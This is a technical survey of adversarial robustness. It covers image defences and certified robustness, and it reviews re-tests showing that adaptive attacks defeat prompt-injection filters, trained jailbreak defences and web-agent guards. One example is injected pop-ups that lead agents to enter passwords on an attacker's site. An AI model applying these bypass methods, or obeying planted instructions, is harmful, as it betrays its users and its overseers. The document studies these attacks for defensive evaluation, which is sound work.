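Of the defences that come without a proof of robustness, adversarial training is the main one that has held up. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up a public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, to track progress on it and its rivals. They run every model against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, only some of which use the gradient. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, because defenders could learn to beat a fixed set. The leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

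On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network published in 2019 had about 60% robust accuracy, against 47% for the network from Mądry and colleagues. The best entries of 2023 reached about 71%. The current leader on RobustBench, from 2024, has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. It was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the 50,000 real ones in the CIFAR-10 training set. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still listed it first.

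*MeanSparse* (2024), the entry in second place, shows why outside attacks matter. It adds a step to an adversarially trained network that blocks small variations of the network's internal values around their average. Adding this step to the leading network raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the step reduced the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without it. RobustBench shows the same pattern on CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes, where robust accuracy appeared to rise from 42.67% to 44.78% and then fell to 42.25%.

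*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher result that is not on the leaderboard, with 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy. The model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, whereas convolutional networks had led the ranking. Training data also made a large difference. A smaller transformer trained only on real CIFAR-10 images kept 56.9% accuracy under a simpler attack. When nine tenths of its training images were synthetic, it kept 73.8%, and its clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%.

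The central idea of adversarial training has not changed since 2017, so better data, larger networks and longer training account for much of the rise. An attacker can still make the best networks misclassify about a quarter of the images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the protection does not carry over to other threat models, so a network trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes may fail when the attacker changes the image in another way.

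*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the leaderboard's test, AutoAttack at 8/255, is unrealistically strong, because it alters images so much that simple detectors catch almost all of them. This is a fair point about attackers who use AutoAttack unmodified. But AutoAttack does not try to avoid detection, and the ten detectors of 2017 failed against attackers who did.

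### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust networks make more mistakes on unaltered images, and papers on defences seldom report how many more. In *VanillaBench*, published in July, Bunzel (2026) calculated the difference for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The table gives the differences in percentage points. The comparison with the same architecture covers only the 90 models for which Bunzel found a published figure for an exact match.

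| Images and allowed change | Models | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to the same architecture | Gap to the best ordinary model | The same gap for the ten most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 7.9 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 4.0 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 14.0 | 29.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 8.5 | 17.9 | 13.1 |

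The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets 0.5% of images wrong, while the leading robust one gets 6.3% wrong, almost 13 times as many. A company that seldom faces attackers would have good reason to turn down the robust model. Bunzel found only two robust models with higher clean accuracy than an ordinary network of the same or a closely related architecture, each by about 0.4 points.

Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model mixes the accuracy lost to robustness with other differences, because the best ordinary models often have newer architectures and far more training data. Comparing models with the same architecture is fairer, and by that measure the loss is shrinking. Ordinary convolutional networks of the kind most common on the leaderboard reach 95% to 96% on CIFAR-10, about two points above the leading robust network. The transformer from Wu and colleagues loses almost nothing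 compared with these networks, although the ordinary networks did not have millions of synthetic images to train on.

In the experiment with the smaller transformer, adding data raised both robustness and accuracy by 17 points, which could not have happened if the two were in strict conflict on these images. So much of the trade-off on CIFAR-10 seems to come from a shortage of training data. The much larger gaps on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet may have the same cause, but nobody has yet closed them.

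### Defences for language models

Researchers who turned to language models mostly went back to weak tests, running their defences against fixed lists of known attack prompts or against general attack programs with small computing budgets. Nasr and colleagues judged this testing worse than the testing of image defences a decade earlier. The 12 defences they re-tested in October 2025 fall into four groups: instructions added to the prompt, further training of the model, separate filters, and checks that depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know.

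Many of the tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where a model handles messages, files and travel bookings while an attacker plants instructions in what it reads. The table compares AgentDojo's own fixed attack with an automated search that adapted to the defence over up to 800 queries. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the defended system still completed.

| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed |
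|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text to trust | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

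The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, whereas the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. A defence tested on that model with the fixed attack would therefore have looked perfect even if it did nothing. Some defences reduced the adaptive success rate, but often made the model much worse at ordinary tasks. PIGuard cut the rate from 100% to 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by almost half.

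Defences that train the model further did no better. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, succeeded 2% of the time in its original evaluation and 96% of the time in the re-test. Adaptive attacks on Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, succeeded every time. Both defences trained the model on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues point out that training against fixed or weak attacks also fails for images, and that only adversarial training that searches for new attacks as the model learns has given real robustness.

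They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked defended models for 20,000 dollars in prizes. Participants defeated every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored below the search.

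Success per attempt was much lower. In the MELON challenge, 1.9% to 11.1% of attempts succeeded without the defence, depending on the model, and 0% to 2.4% succeeded with it. MELON lowered the rate for five of the six models, so it would probably frustrate a casual attacker. But it would not stop a determined attacker, since participants still produced 69 successful attacks against it.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether attacks exist, not how many resources they require, and they gave the attacker ample computing power. They left out systems that fix their plan of action before reading any outside material, because most of the attacks could not have worked on them. They consider such systems useful for only a limited set of tasks. Their result covers only defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist malicious text.

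### Defences for web agents

Web agents are models that operate websites for a user by clicking and typing. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested defences for agents that see only screenshots and for agents that also receive a list of the page's interactive elements. Its 360 mock pages contained pop-ups that looked ordinary but led the agent to a harmful action, such as entering a password on the attacker's site. An attack counted as a success only if the agent completed the harmful action before the defence intervened.

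Across 21 combinations of agent and defence, adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average. Adaptation explains only a small part of this, because the fixed pages already succeeded about 90% of the time without a defence, and most defences barely changed that. Adaptation made a large difference against the three defences that had offered substantial protection. Against SnapGuard, which analyses screenshots, the success rate rose from 16% to 81% for one type of agent and from 24% to 78% for the other. For the screenshot-only agent, it rose from 61% to 88% against a guard that compares each action with the user's task, and from 37% to 70% against a defence that shows the agent examples of safe behaviour.

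Several of these defences had stopped nearly all attacks in an older benchmark whose pop-ups stated the harmful goal openly. They had apparently learned to detect suspicious wording, which the new pop-ups lack. A defence that receives only the screenshot also has too little information, because the screenshot does not show the link's destination. Improving such a detector could not fully remove this weakness, but a designer can remove it by giving the defence access to the page's code.

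Zhang and colleagues then retrained one detector on their own attack pages, and the attack's success rate fell to 0%. But the detector's false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from about 1% to 39% for one type of agent and 77% for the other. The success rates before retraining, 87% and 91.5%, were for the fixed pages, so the 0% shows that the detector recognises attacks like those it was trained on, but not whether it would stop an attacker who adapted again. All the main tests used one small model as the agent, though the same pages worked almost as well on two others.

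### The argument that the field has stalled

Rando and colleagues draw on this history in their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers, and that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress.

Their most important point for defenders is that programs are worse at finding strong attacks in text than in images. With images, a program can follow the gradient to a near-worst case, which is why adversarial training works and why a tester can trust a good score. Text consists of separate words, so the gradient is much less help, and no formula defines what counts as a harmful answer. People still find better attacks than programs do. A defender therefore has no automatic source of strong attacks to train against, and a tester who finds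 nothing cannot tell whether the model is safe or the search was poor.

If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the one that grades the test, it can score almost perfectly because the grading model misses the same failures as the filter. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers often cannot repeat a result.

The paper answers three other views besides the one that newer models are already harder to attack. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real security. Rando and colleagues accept that both kinds of research have value, but want researchers to say which they are doing. A loosely defined attack is enough to show that a deployed system can cause harm. To advance scientific understanding, they recommend studying narrow problems with exact rules, such as jailbreaks in which the attacker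 may add only a prefix of fixed length. They argue that if researchers cannot solve those, there is little hope of solving the general problem.

Some argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas an image classifier must label some pictures "guacamole" and not others. Others reply that the same knowledge can be expressed in many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent questions. Methods that look for signs of harmful behaviour inside the model also resemble the detectors that failed in 2017, and researchers have already broken some of these methods.

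Others argue that companies don't need a perfect model if several layers of protection make failure rare. Rando and colleagues agree that the layers commercial developers now use have protected users. But they worry that outsiders can't properly test complicated and secret systems, so serious flaws may stay hidden.

The paper makes a strong case that progress is hard to measure, but a weaker one for its title, which says that the field is not making any, because tests that cannot reliably detect progress cannot reliably show its absence. Making attacks harder would also be progress for most defenders, even if some attack always succeeds. The re-test by Nasr and colleagues contains some evidence of this. Among successful searches, the median number of queries before the first success against Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 13 without a defence to 46 with PIGuard.

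### Whether repeated failure shows a limit

The four re-tests from 2017 to 2025 covered 44 defences, of which 42 failed at least in part. These defences used very different ideas, and their failure rate did not fall as testing improved. The same pattern then appeared in language models, where the inputs and defences are different. If the right method were easy to find, researchers would probably have found it after so many attempts.

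Carlini is an author of all four re-tests, the guidelines and the position paper, so the evidence comes largely from one circle of researchers. This concern is weakened because they published code for their attacks on the image defences, and almost all the authors Tramèr and colleagues contacted accepted the results. Zhang and colleagues, a different group, also found high failure rates.

A more serious problem is that the 42 failures are not independent. Seven came from the same mistake, hiding the gradient, and most of the language-model defences had never faced a strong adaptive attack before publication. Researchers who select a defence because it passes a weak test are likely to select one that exploits the test's weakness. We can therefore learn much more from such failures about how researchers tested than about what defences can achieve.

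The results also do not show that order of play alone decides the contest, because that would require defences of every design to fail once attackers can study them. Athalye and colleagues left out two defences with proofs, and Nasr and colleagues left out systems with a fixed plan. Attackers have been able to study adversarial training since 2017, and it has kept roughly the accuracy first reported for it. Later versions have raised its best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 25 percentage points, to about 75%. A theoretical limit could still lie above that, but the only available estimate, from Prescott and colleagues' work on concentration, puts it above 93%.

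The evidence for language models is harder to interpret because no defence in these re-tests was equivalent to adversarial training for images. This could reflect a real limit or the lack of a strong automatic attack to train against. If researchers develop such an attack and models trained against it still fail, the case for a limit will be much stronger.

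## Certified defences: what they prove and how far they reach

In 2018, researchers who had worked on both attacks and defences argued that the field should build tools to verify models instead of only testing them, and that these tools could eventually give defenders a fundamental advantage. Testing gives only a lower limit on how often a model fails, but a defender needs an upper limit. A certificate proves that no attack within its stated limits, including one not yet invented, can make the model fail on a particular input.

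Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a stated ε. The model's true robust accuracy lies between this figure and its accuracy under the best known attacks. If a network has a certified robust accuracy of 60% and keeps 75% accuracy under attack, nobody knows whether the 15% of images that withstand the attacks but lack certificates are safe. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of work on certificates, adds that a certificate shows an answer to be stable, not correct. If a model mistakes a cat for a dog, a certificate for that image guarantees that the model will make the same mistake on every image within ε of it.

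### Checking a trained network

The most direct way to get a certificate is to check a trained network. A verification program translates the network, the image and the budget into constraints, adds the condition that a wrong label scores higher than the correct one, and passes them all to a solver. Any solution is an adversarial example, and if the solver proves that none exists, the image has a certificate.

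Exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which limits the size of network it can handle in practice. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. Even those networks needed a kind of training that made them less expressive.

Relaxed methods save time by computing a range guaranteed to contain each value in the network. Suppose an input *x* lies between 0 and 1, one unit computes *u* = *x* + 0.5, and another computes *v* = *x*. The output, *u* − *v*, is always 0.5. A method that tracks only ranges gives 0.5 to 1.5 for *u* and 0 to 1 for *v*, and therefore −0.5 to 1.5 for the output. It can't prove that the output stays positive, because the ranges don't record that *u* and *v* rise together.

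This slack builds up from layer to layer, so a relaxed method often fails to certify a robust network. Splitting the input range into smaller pieces removes the slack, but halving the range of each value in a CIFAR-10 image already produces 2<sup>3072</sup> pieces. More refined methods reduce the slack by tracking some relations between values, but they need more computation.

Developers can also train a network so that loose ranges are good enough. Cohen and colleagues note that a leading method of this type constrained its networks so heavily that many of their weights became zero. Scale remains a problem for verification. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) reports that for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, even the best-known verification competitions include only networks with fewer than a million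 parameters.

### Networks that cannot magnify small changes

A developer can avoid the solver by building a network whose Lipschitz constant is known in advance. Take a classifier with two classes that computes a score *f*(*x*) and chooses the class by the score's sign. If the score's Lipschitz constant is at most *K*, then the label cannot change within a distance of

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{K}.$$

If an image has a score of 0.4, the attacker has to lower the score by at least 0.4 to change its sign. With *K* = 1, this takes a change to the image of ℓ2 length 0.4 or more, so the image is certified at ε = 36/255 (about 0.14). With *K* = 10, a change of length 0.04 might be enough, so the same score gives no certificate at 36/255.

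With more than two classes, the gap between the two highest scores replaces |*f*(*x*)|, and the divisor becomes *K*√2 because the two scores can move in opposite directions. A large gap alone does not make a prediction robust. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary network had a gap of 10.2 between its top two scores, yet the gap fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

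Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit on *K* for the whole network, but usually a loose one. If each of 32 layers can stretch a change in its input by a factor of up to 1.2, the product is about 340. The true figure may be far lower, because the change that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. The product is exact if every layer preserves length, as rotations and other orthogonal matrices do.

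In principle, a defender with two classes loses nothing by accepting this constraint. For any classifier, we can score an image by its distance from the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the certified radius equals the true distance the attacker has to cover. Brau and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof that networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any such score as closely as desired on a bounded set of inputs. So if a robust classifier exists, there is also a network for which nearly all of that robustness can be certified. That network might be too large to run, and training might not find it. Nobody has extended the proof to networks with several outputs.

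### LipNeXt

An early design, Parseval Networks (2017), added a penalty that pushed each weight matrix towards orthogonality but did not guarantee it. Later designs computed the weights with a formula that always produces a suitable matrix, but this slowed training and kept the networks small.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) removed much of this overhead. An ordinary training step adds a small correction to a matrix, which destroys its orthogonality. LipNeXt instead multiplies the matrix by a small rotation. Calculating the rotation exactly takes a lot of computation, so LipNeXt uses the first few terms of a series, which is accurate when the steps are small. After each pass through the training data, it replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one so that errors do not accumulate.

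An image network must also combine information from neighbouring positions. It normally does this with convolutions, which take weighted sums of nearby values. Hu and colleagues argue that a convolution within one channel preserves length only if exactly one weight is non-zero and that weight is 1 or −1, which turns the convolution into a shift. Their proof has a gap, but the result holds when the image is at least about twice as wide as the convolution's window. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of the four directions, and mixes the channels with rotations. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Between these steps, the network takes the absolute value of three quarters of the numbers, which never increases the distance between two inputs.

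The table compares LipNeXt with two earlier designs on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give certified robust accuracy at each ℓ2 budget.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
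| Cayley, with synthetic images | 68 million | 86.7% | 77.7% | 66.9% | 54.3% |
| LipNeXt, with synthetic images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The best certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 20 percentage points in about five years. Better layers explain only part of this. When researchers put the 2021 layers into a larger network and added synthetic images to its training set, they came within 1.5 points of LipNeXt at 108/255, with less than a seventh of its parameters. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified robust accuracy, but they doubt that more data can keep helping indefinitely. Enlarging a network without adding data can even lower its certified accuracy. Without synthetic images, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters had 45.9% certified accuracy at 108/255, more than the version four times its size.

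On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained networks with one and two billion parameters, using a separate network for each perturbation budget. With two billion parameters, they reached 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy for ε = 36/255, and 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy for ε = 1. The best earlier network of this type in their comparison had reached only 14.2% certified accuracy at ε = 1. The gain was much smaller at ε = 36/255, where a BRONet with 86 million parameters and synthetic training images had already reached 40.7%. The new network improved on that by half a point with about 23 times as many parameters.

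Certificates are evidence against the claim that the attacker wins just by moving after the defender. An attacker who knows every parameter of LipNeXt and can search indefinitely still cannot change its answer on a certified image while staying within the stated perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 36/255, more than four fifths of the test images are certified.

### Randomized smoothing

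Cohen and colleagues took a different approach that works with any classifier, however large. They add random noise to many copies of an image, classify every copy, and return the label that gets the most votes. The noise added to each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If label A wins a share *p*<sub>A</sub> of the votes and the runner-up gets *p*<sub>B</sub>, the winner cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

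$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *z*, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is its inverse. Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.1) is about −1.28, so if σ = 0.5 and the votes split 90% to 10%, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. A 99% to 1% split gives 1.16.

When an attacker changes the image, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. Class A loses votes fastest when all its votes lie on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. Cohen and colleagues proved that no classifier with the same vote shares can do worse, and *R* is the distance at which this worst case reaches a tie. Flat boundaries are also the extreme case in the geometry behind some of the impossibility theorems, but here that geometry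 provides a guarantee for the defender.

The guarantee is probabilistic because nobody can compute the exact vote shares of a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for *p*<sub>A</sub>. With these settings, the chance of reporting too large a radius was at most 0.1% for each image. Hu and colleagues consider even this too high for security-critical uses, and note that greater confidence takes more copies. But if 99% of the 100,000 copies agree, the permitted chance of error can be lowered from one in a thousand to one in a billion without adding copies, and the radius shrinks by less than 2%.

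Computing time is a more serious drawback. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture by smoothing took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, whereas a Lipschitz network needs a single pass. For labelling every pixel of a street scene, Massena and colleagues found their Lipschitz certificates about 600 times faster than smoothing. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up in smoothing from tracking the noise through a linear approximation of the network. A defender who needs only the label can use far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the system gave no answer on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause this failure by moving an image to a point within its certified radius where the vote is nearly tied.

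### How the two approaches compare

Smoothing has produced much higher certified accuracy on ImageNet. At a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images in 2019. Later that year, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* raised this to 56% by adversarially training the underlying classifier. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached 71% without training anything, by passing each noisy copy through an existing image generator that removes noise and then through an existing classifier.

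Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested this method at larger radii in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. The table sets their ImageNet figures beside the others.

| System | Guarantee | ε | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | Certain | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | Certain | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | Probabilistic | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
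| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | Probabilistic | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing with noise removal, tested by Sun and colleagues | Probabilistic | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% |
| Smoothing with noise removal, tested by Sun and colleagues | Probabilistic | 1.0 | 74.4% | 52.4% |

A certificate at 0.5 also covers every smaller budget. The method of Carlini and colleagues therefore certifies at least 71% of images at 36/255, where LipNeXt certifies 41.2%. Smoothing benefits because it can use the best existing models, including transformers. A Lipschitz network cannot include standard attention, the central operation of every transformer, because attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention multiplies parts of the input by each other, so its response to a small change can grow without limit as the input grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified by the Lipschitz approach at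 radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

On CIFAR-10 the two approaches are much closer. Smoothing with noise removal reached 57.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, against 55.8% for LipNeXt at a slightly smaller radius of 108/255. LipNeXt had higher clean accuracy, 92.7% against 86.6%.

A defender who uses smoothing must choose how much noise to add. On CIFAR-10, noise of σ = 0.25 left clean accuracy at 86.6% but certified nothing at radius 1.0. Noise of σ = 1.0 certified 19.3% at that radius but cut clean accuracy to 48.0%. Sun and colleagues therefore built a system that chooses σ separately for each image. A label vote is valid only if σ stays the same when the attacker perturbs the image, so a second smoothed network chooses σ and certifies that choice. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii.

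The adaptive system beat earlier ones that adapt the noise, but its advantage over fixed noise is narrow. On ImageNet, fixed noise of σ = 0.5 did better at every radius up to 1.5. At radius 1.0, its certified accuracy was 52.4%, against 48.0% for the adaptive system. The adaptive system was ahead at radius 2.0, where it certified 17.0% and fixed noise certified none. Adapting the noise therefore extends the range of radii that one system can cover, but on these figures it loses some accuracy at the smaller radii.

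### How small the certified changes are

These budgets are much smaller than those attackers usually get in experiments. An ℓ2 change of 36/255 can alter one colour value by 36 steps. Spread evenly, it alters each value by about 0.65 steps in a CIFAR-10 image and by less than 0.1 steps in a 224×224 ImageNet image. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows an ℓ2 change about 12 times as large.

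For smoothing, the gap between the two distances is a theoretical barrier. Cohen and colleagues proved that, if the vote shares are all we know about the classifier, the changes that we can rule out form exactly a ball of ℓ2 radius *R*. To cover every ℓ∞ change of size ε in an image with *n* values, the ball has to reach the corners of a cube, which requires

$$R\ge\varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

An ℓ2 radius of 1.75 is just large enough to cover changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image. At that radius, the smoothed classifiers in Sun and colleagues' main comparison certified at most 8.8% of the images. Adversarially trained networks still classify about 74% correctly under attacks limited to 8/255. Since adversarial training has held up well in re-tests, most of the gap is probably due to how little robustness the proofs can capture.

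The requirement is harder to meet for larger images. For an ImageNet picture, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 requires a radius of about 12.2. The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, we can't conclude that *p*<sub>A</sub> is exactly 1, so the largest radius we can certify at the 0.1% error level is about 3.8σ. A radius of 12.2 would need noise with a standard deviation more than three times the whole colour range, which would obscure any picture. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ.

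Cohen and colleagues point out that larger versions of the same picture remain recognisable under more noise, because a viewer or a network can average neighbouring pixels. If the noise level σ can grow in proportion to the picture's width, the certified change per value need not shrink. But the best ImageNet results so far have used noise levels similar to those for CIFAR-10, so in practice the barrier remains.

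Neither of these limits applies to verification methods that work with ℓ∞ changes directly, though those methods have the problems of slack and scale already described. The barrier for smoothing also assumes that the defender uses only the votes, so a method that used more knowledge of the classifier could prove more.

Certification also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The best LipNeXt gets 7.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images wrong, while the best network without certificates gets 0.5% wrong. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt misclassifies 43% of unaltered ImageNet images when trained for a budget of 36/255 and 59% when trained for a budget of 1. A developer would be unlikely to accept such a loss of accuracy for protection against changes this small.

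No certificate covers a change outside its stated set, such as turning the photograph by a few degrees. Researchers can write separate certificates for other sets. In 2024, for instance, Pal and colleagues certified a classifier against attackers who can change a few pixels to any colour. The classifier divides the space of images into boxes, and they tested it on small grey images of digits and clothing. Nobody can list every kind of change that preserves a picture's meaning, so a defender who collects certificates may still miss some.

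### Certificates that turned out to be wrong

A proof protects a system only if the system meets the proof's assumptions. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) describes a recent failure to meet them. Some smoothed systems discard noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure, then put the vote shares among the remaining copies into the usual formula. Suppose a system discards nine copies in ten and 90% of the rest vote for label A. The formula's proof concerns the share of all copies that vote for A, which is only 9%. An attacker who alters the image changes both which copies the system discards and how the rest vote.

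In one example from Khilji and colleagues, the formula gives a certified radius of 0.19, but the label changes at a distance of 0.10. They also found label changes inside the supposed safe radius of a filter released by other researchers. Counting the discarded copies in the total restores a valid certificate, usually with a smaller radius. They proved that the shares among the remaining copies alone cannot guarantee any radius above zero for every possible filter.

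Errors in code can have the same effect. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference program for an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius within which attacks still succeeded. A common method of estimating how much a layer can stretch its input approaches the true value from below, so stopping too early makes *K* too small and every radius too large. LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers to save time, so its guarantee depends on rounding errors as well as on its theorems.

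These mistakes are easier to fix than a broken empirical defence, because a reviewer can find the faulty step and the correction usually leaves a smaller but valid guarantee. An adaptive attack that defeats a defence without a proof may leave nothing to correct.

### Attempts to certify language models

Some certification methods also work for text if we replace the distance between images with a count of edits. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher that bounds how much each layer of a text classifier can magnify an edit. One pass through the network then gives the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that cannot change the label. The method needs layers with a known limit on this magnification, so it cannot be used with standard attention, and therefore not with the usual language models.

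Smoothing works without access to the model's internals. SmoothLLM, an early defence of this type, makes many copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces the assumption with a probability estimated from two known kinds of attack. Its bound is more realistic but applies only to attacks that behave like those two. The bound does not cover prompts designed to survive random changes, so it lacks the main advantage of a certificate.

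Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid assumptions about the attack in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They divide the prompt into a fixed part and a part the attacker may alter, randomly remove tokens from the second part, and take a vote over many shortened versions. The guarantee comes from counting how many versions could contain an altered token.

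A simple calculation shows what such a vote can prove. Suppose that the alterable part has 100 tokens, each version keeps 10 of them at random, and the attacker has changed 3. The probability that a version contains none of the changed tokens is

$$\frac{90\times 89\times 88}{100\times 99\times 98}\approx 0.73.$$

The attacker can therefore influence at most 27% of the votes, so a refusal that wins more than 77% of the original vote keeps its majority. If the attacker changes 20 tokens, the length of the suffix in a well-known automated attack, only about 10% of versions contain none of the changed tokens. To raise that share to even half, the defender could keep at most 3 of the 100 tokens in each version, which is seldom enough for a model to tell what the request means.

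Cheng and colleagues address the loss of meaning by training the model to work with incomplete prompts. On Llama-3, their method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter characters. These figures come from tests against particular attacks and are not proofs of robustness. Given the history of such tests, it seems prudent to wait for an attack adapted to this defence before judging how well it works.

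Jailbreaks pose a harder problem because they have no natural ε. A certificate around a forbidden request can show that the model refuses every version with three altered words, but the attacker can write a different request. To prevent this, a certificate would have to cover every prompt that asks for the same forbidden knowledge, and nobody has a formal description of that set.

The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much a prompt's meaning has changed. Adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, and replacing one ingredient can make a recipe poisonous. A model that gave the same answer to every prompt within a few edits of a given prompt would be certifiably robust, but it would often be wrong because some of those edits change what the right answer is.

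## Measurements of attack and defence as computing power grows

Certificates cover only small changes to images and hardly any attacks on language models. For most systems, the practical question is how much computing power an attack needs. Testing one attack against one defence is a poor way to answer it, because both sides will have more computing power next year. Measuring results as both sides use more computing power shows which one gains.

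Success rates at a fixed budget can hide large differences in how much computation an attack needs. Suppose one model complies with a harmful request on the first attempt, while another refuses nine versions of it and complies with the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts gives both models an attack success rate of 100%, as Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Under Pressure*. They instead counted the arithmetic operations an attack needs to succeed on half of the test requests. The table shows their results, in trillions of operations, for two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models.

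| Attack | Cost, 0.5 billion parameters | Cost, 7 billion parameters | Increase | Success within ten steps, smaller model | Success within ten steps, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search guided by the model's gradient | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20-fold | 99% | 73% |
| Second language model rewrites the prompt | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold | 99% | 97% |
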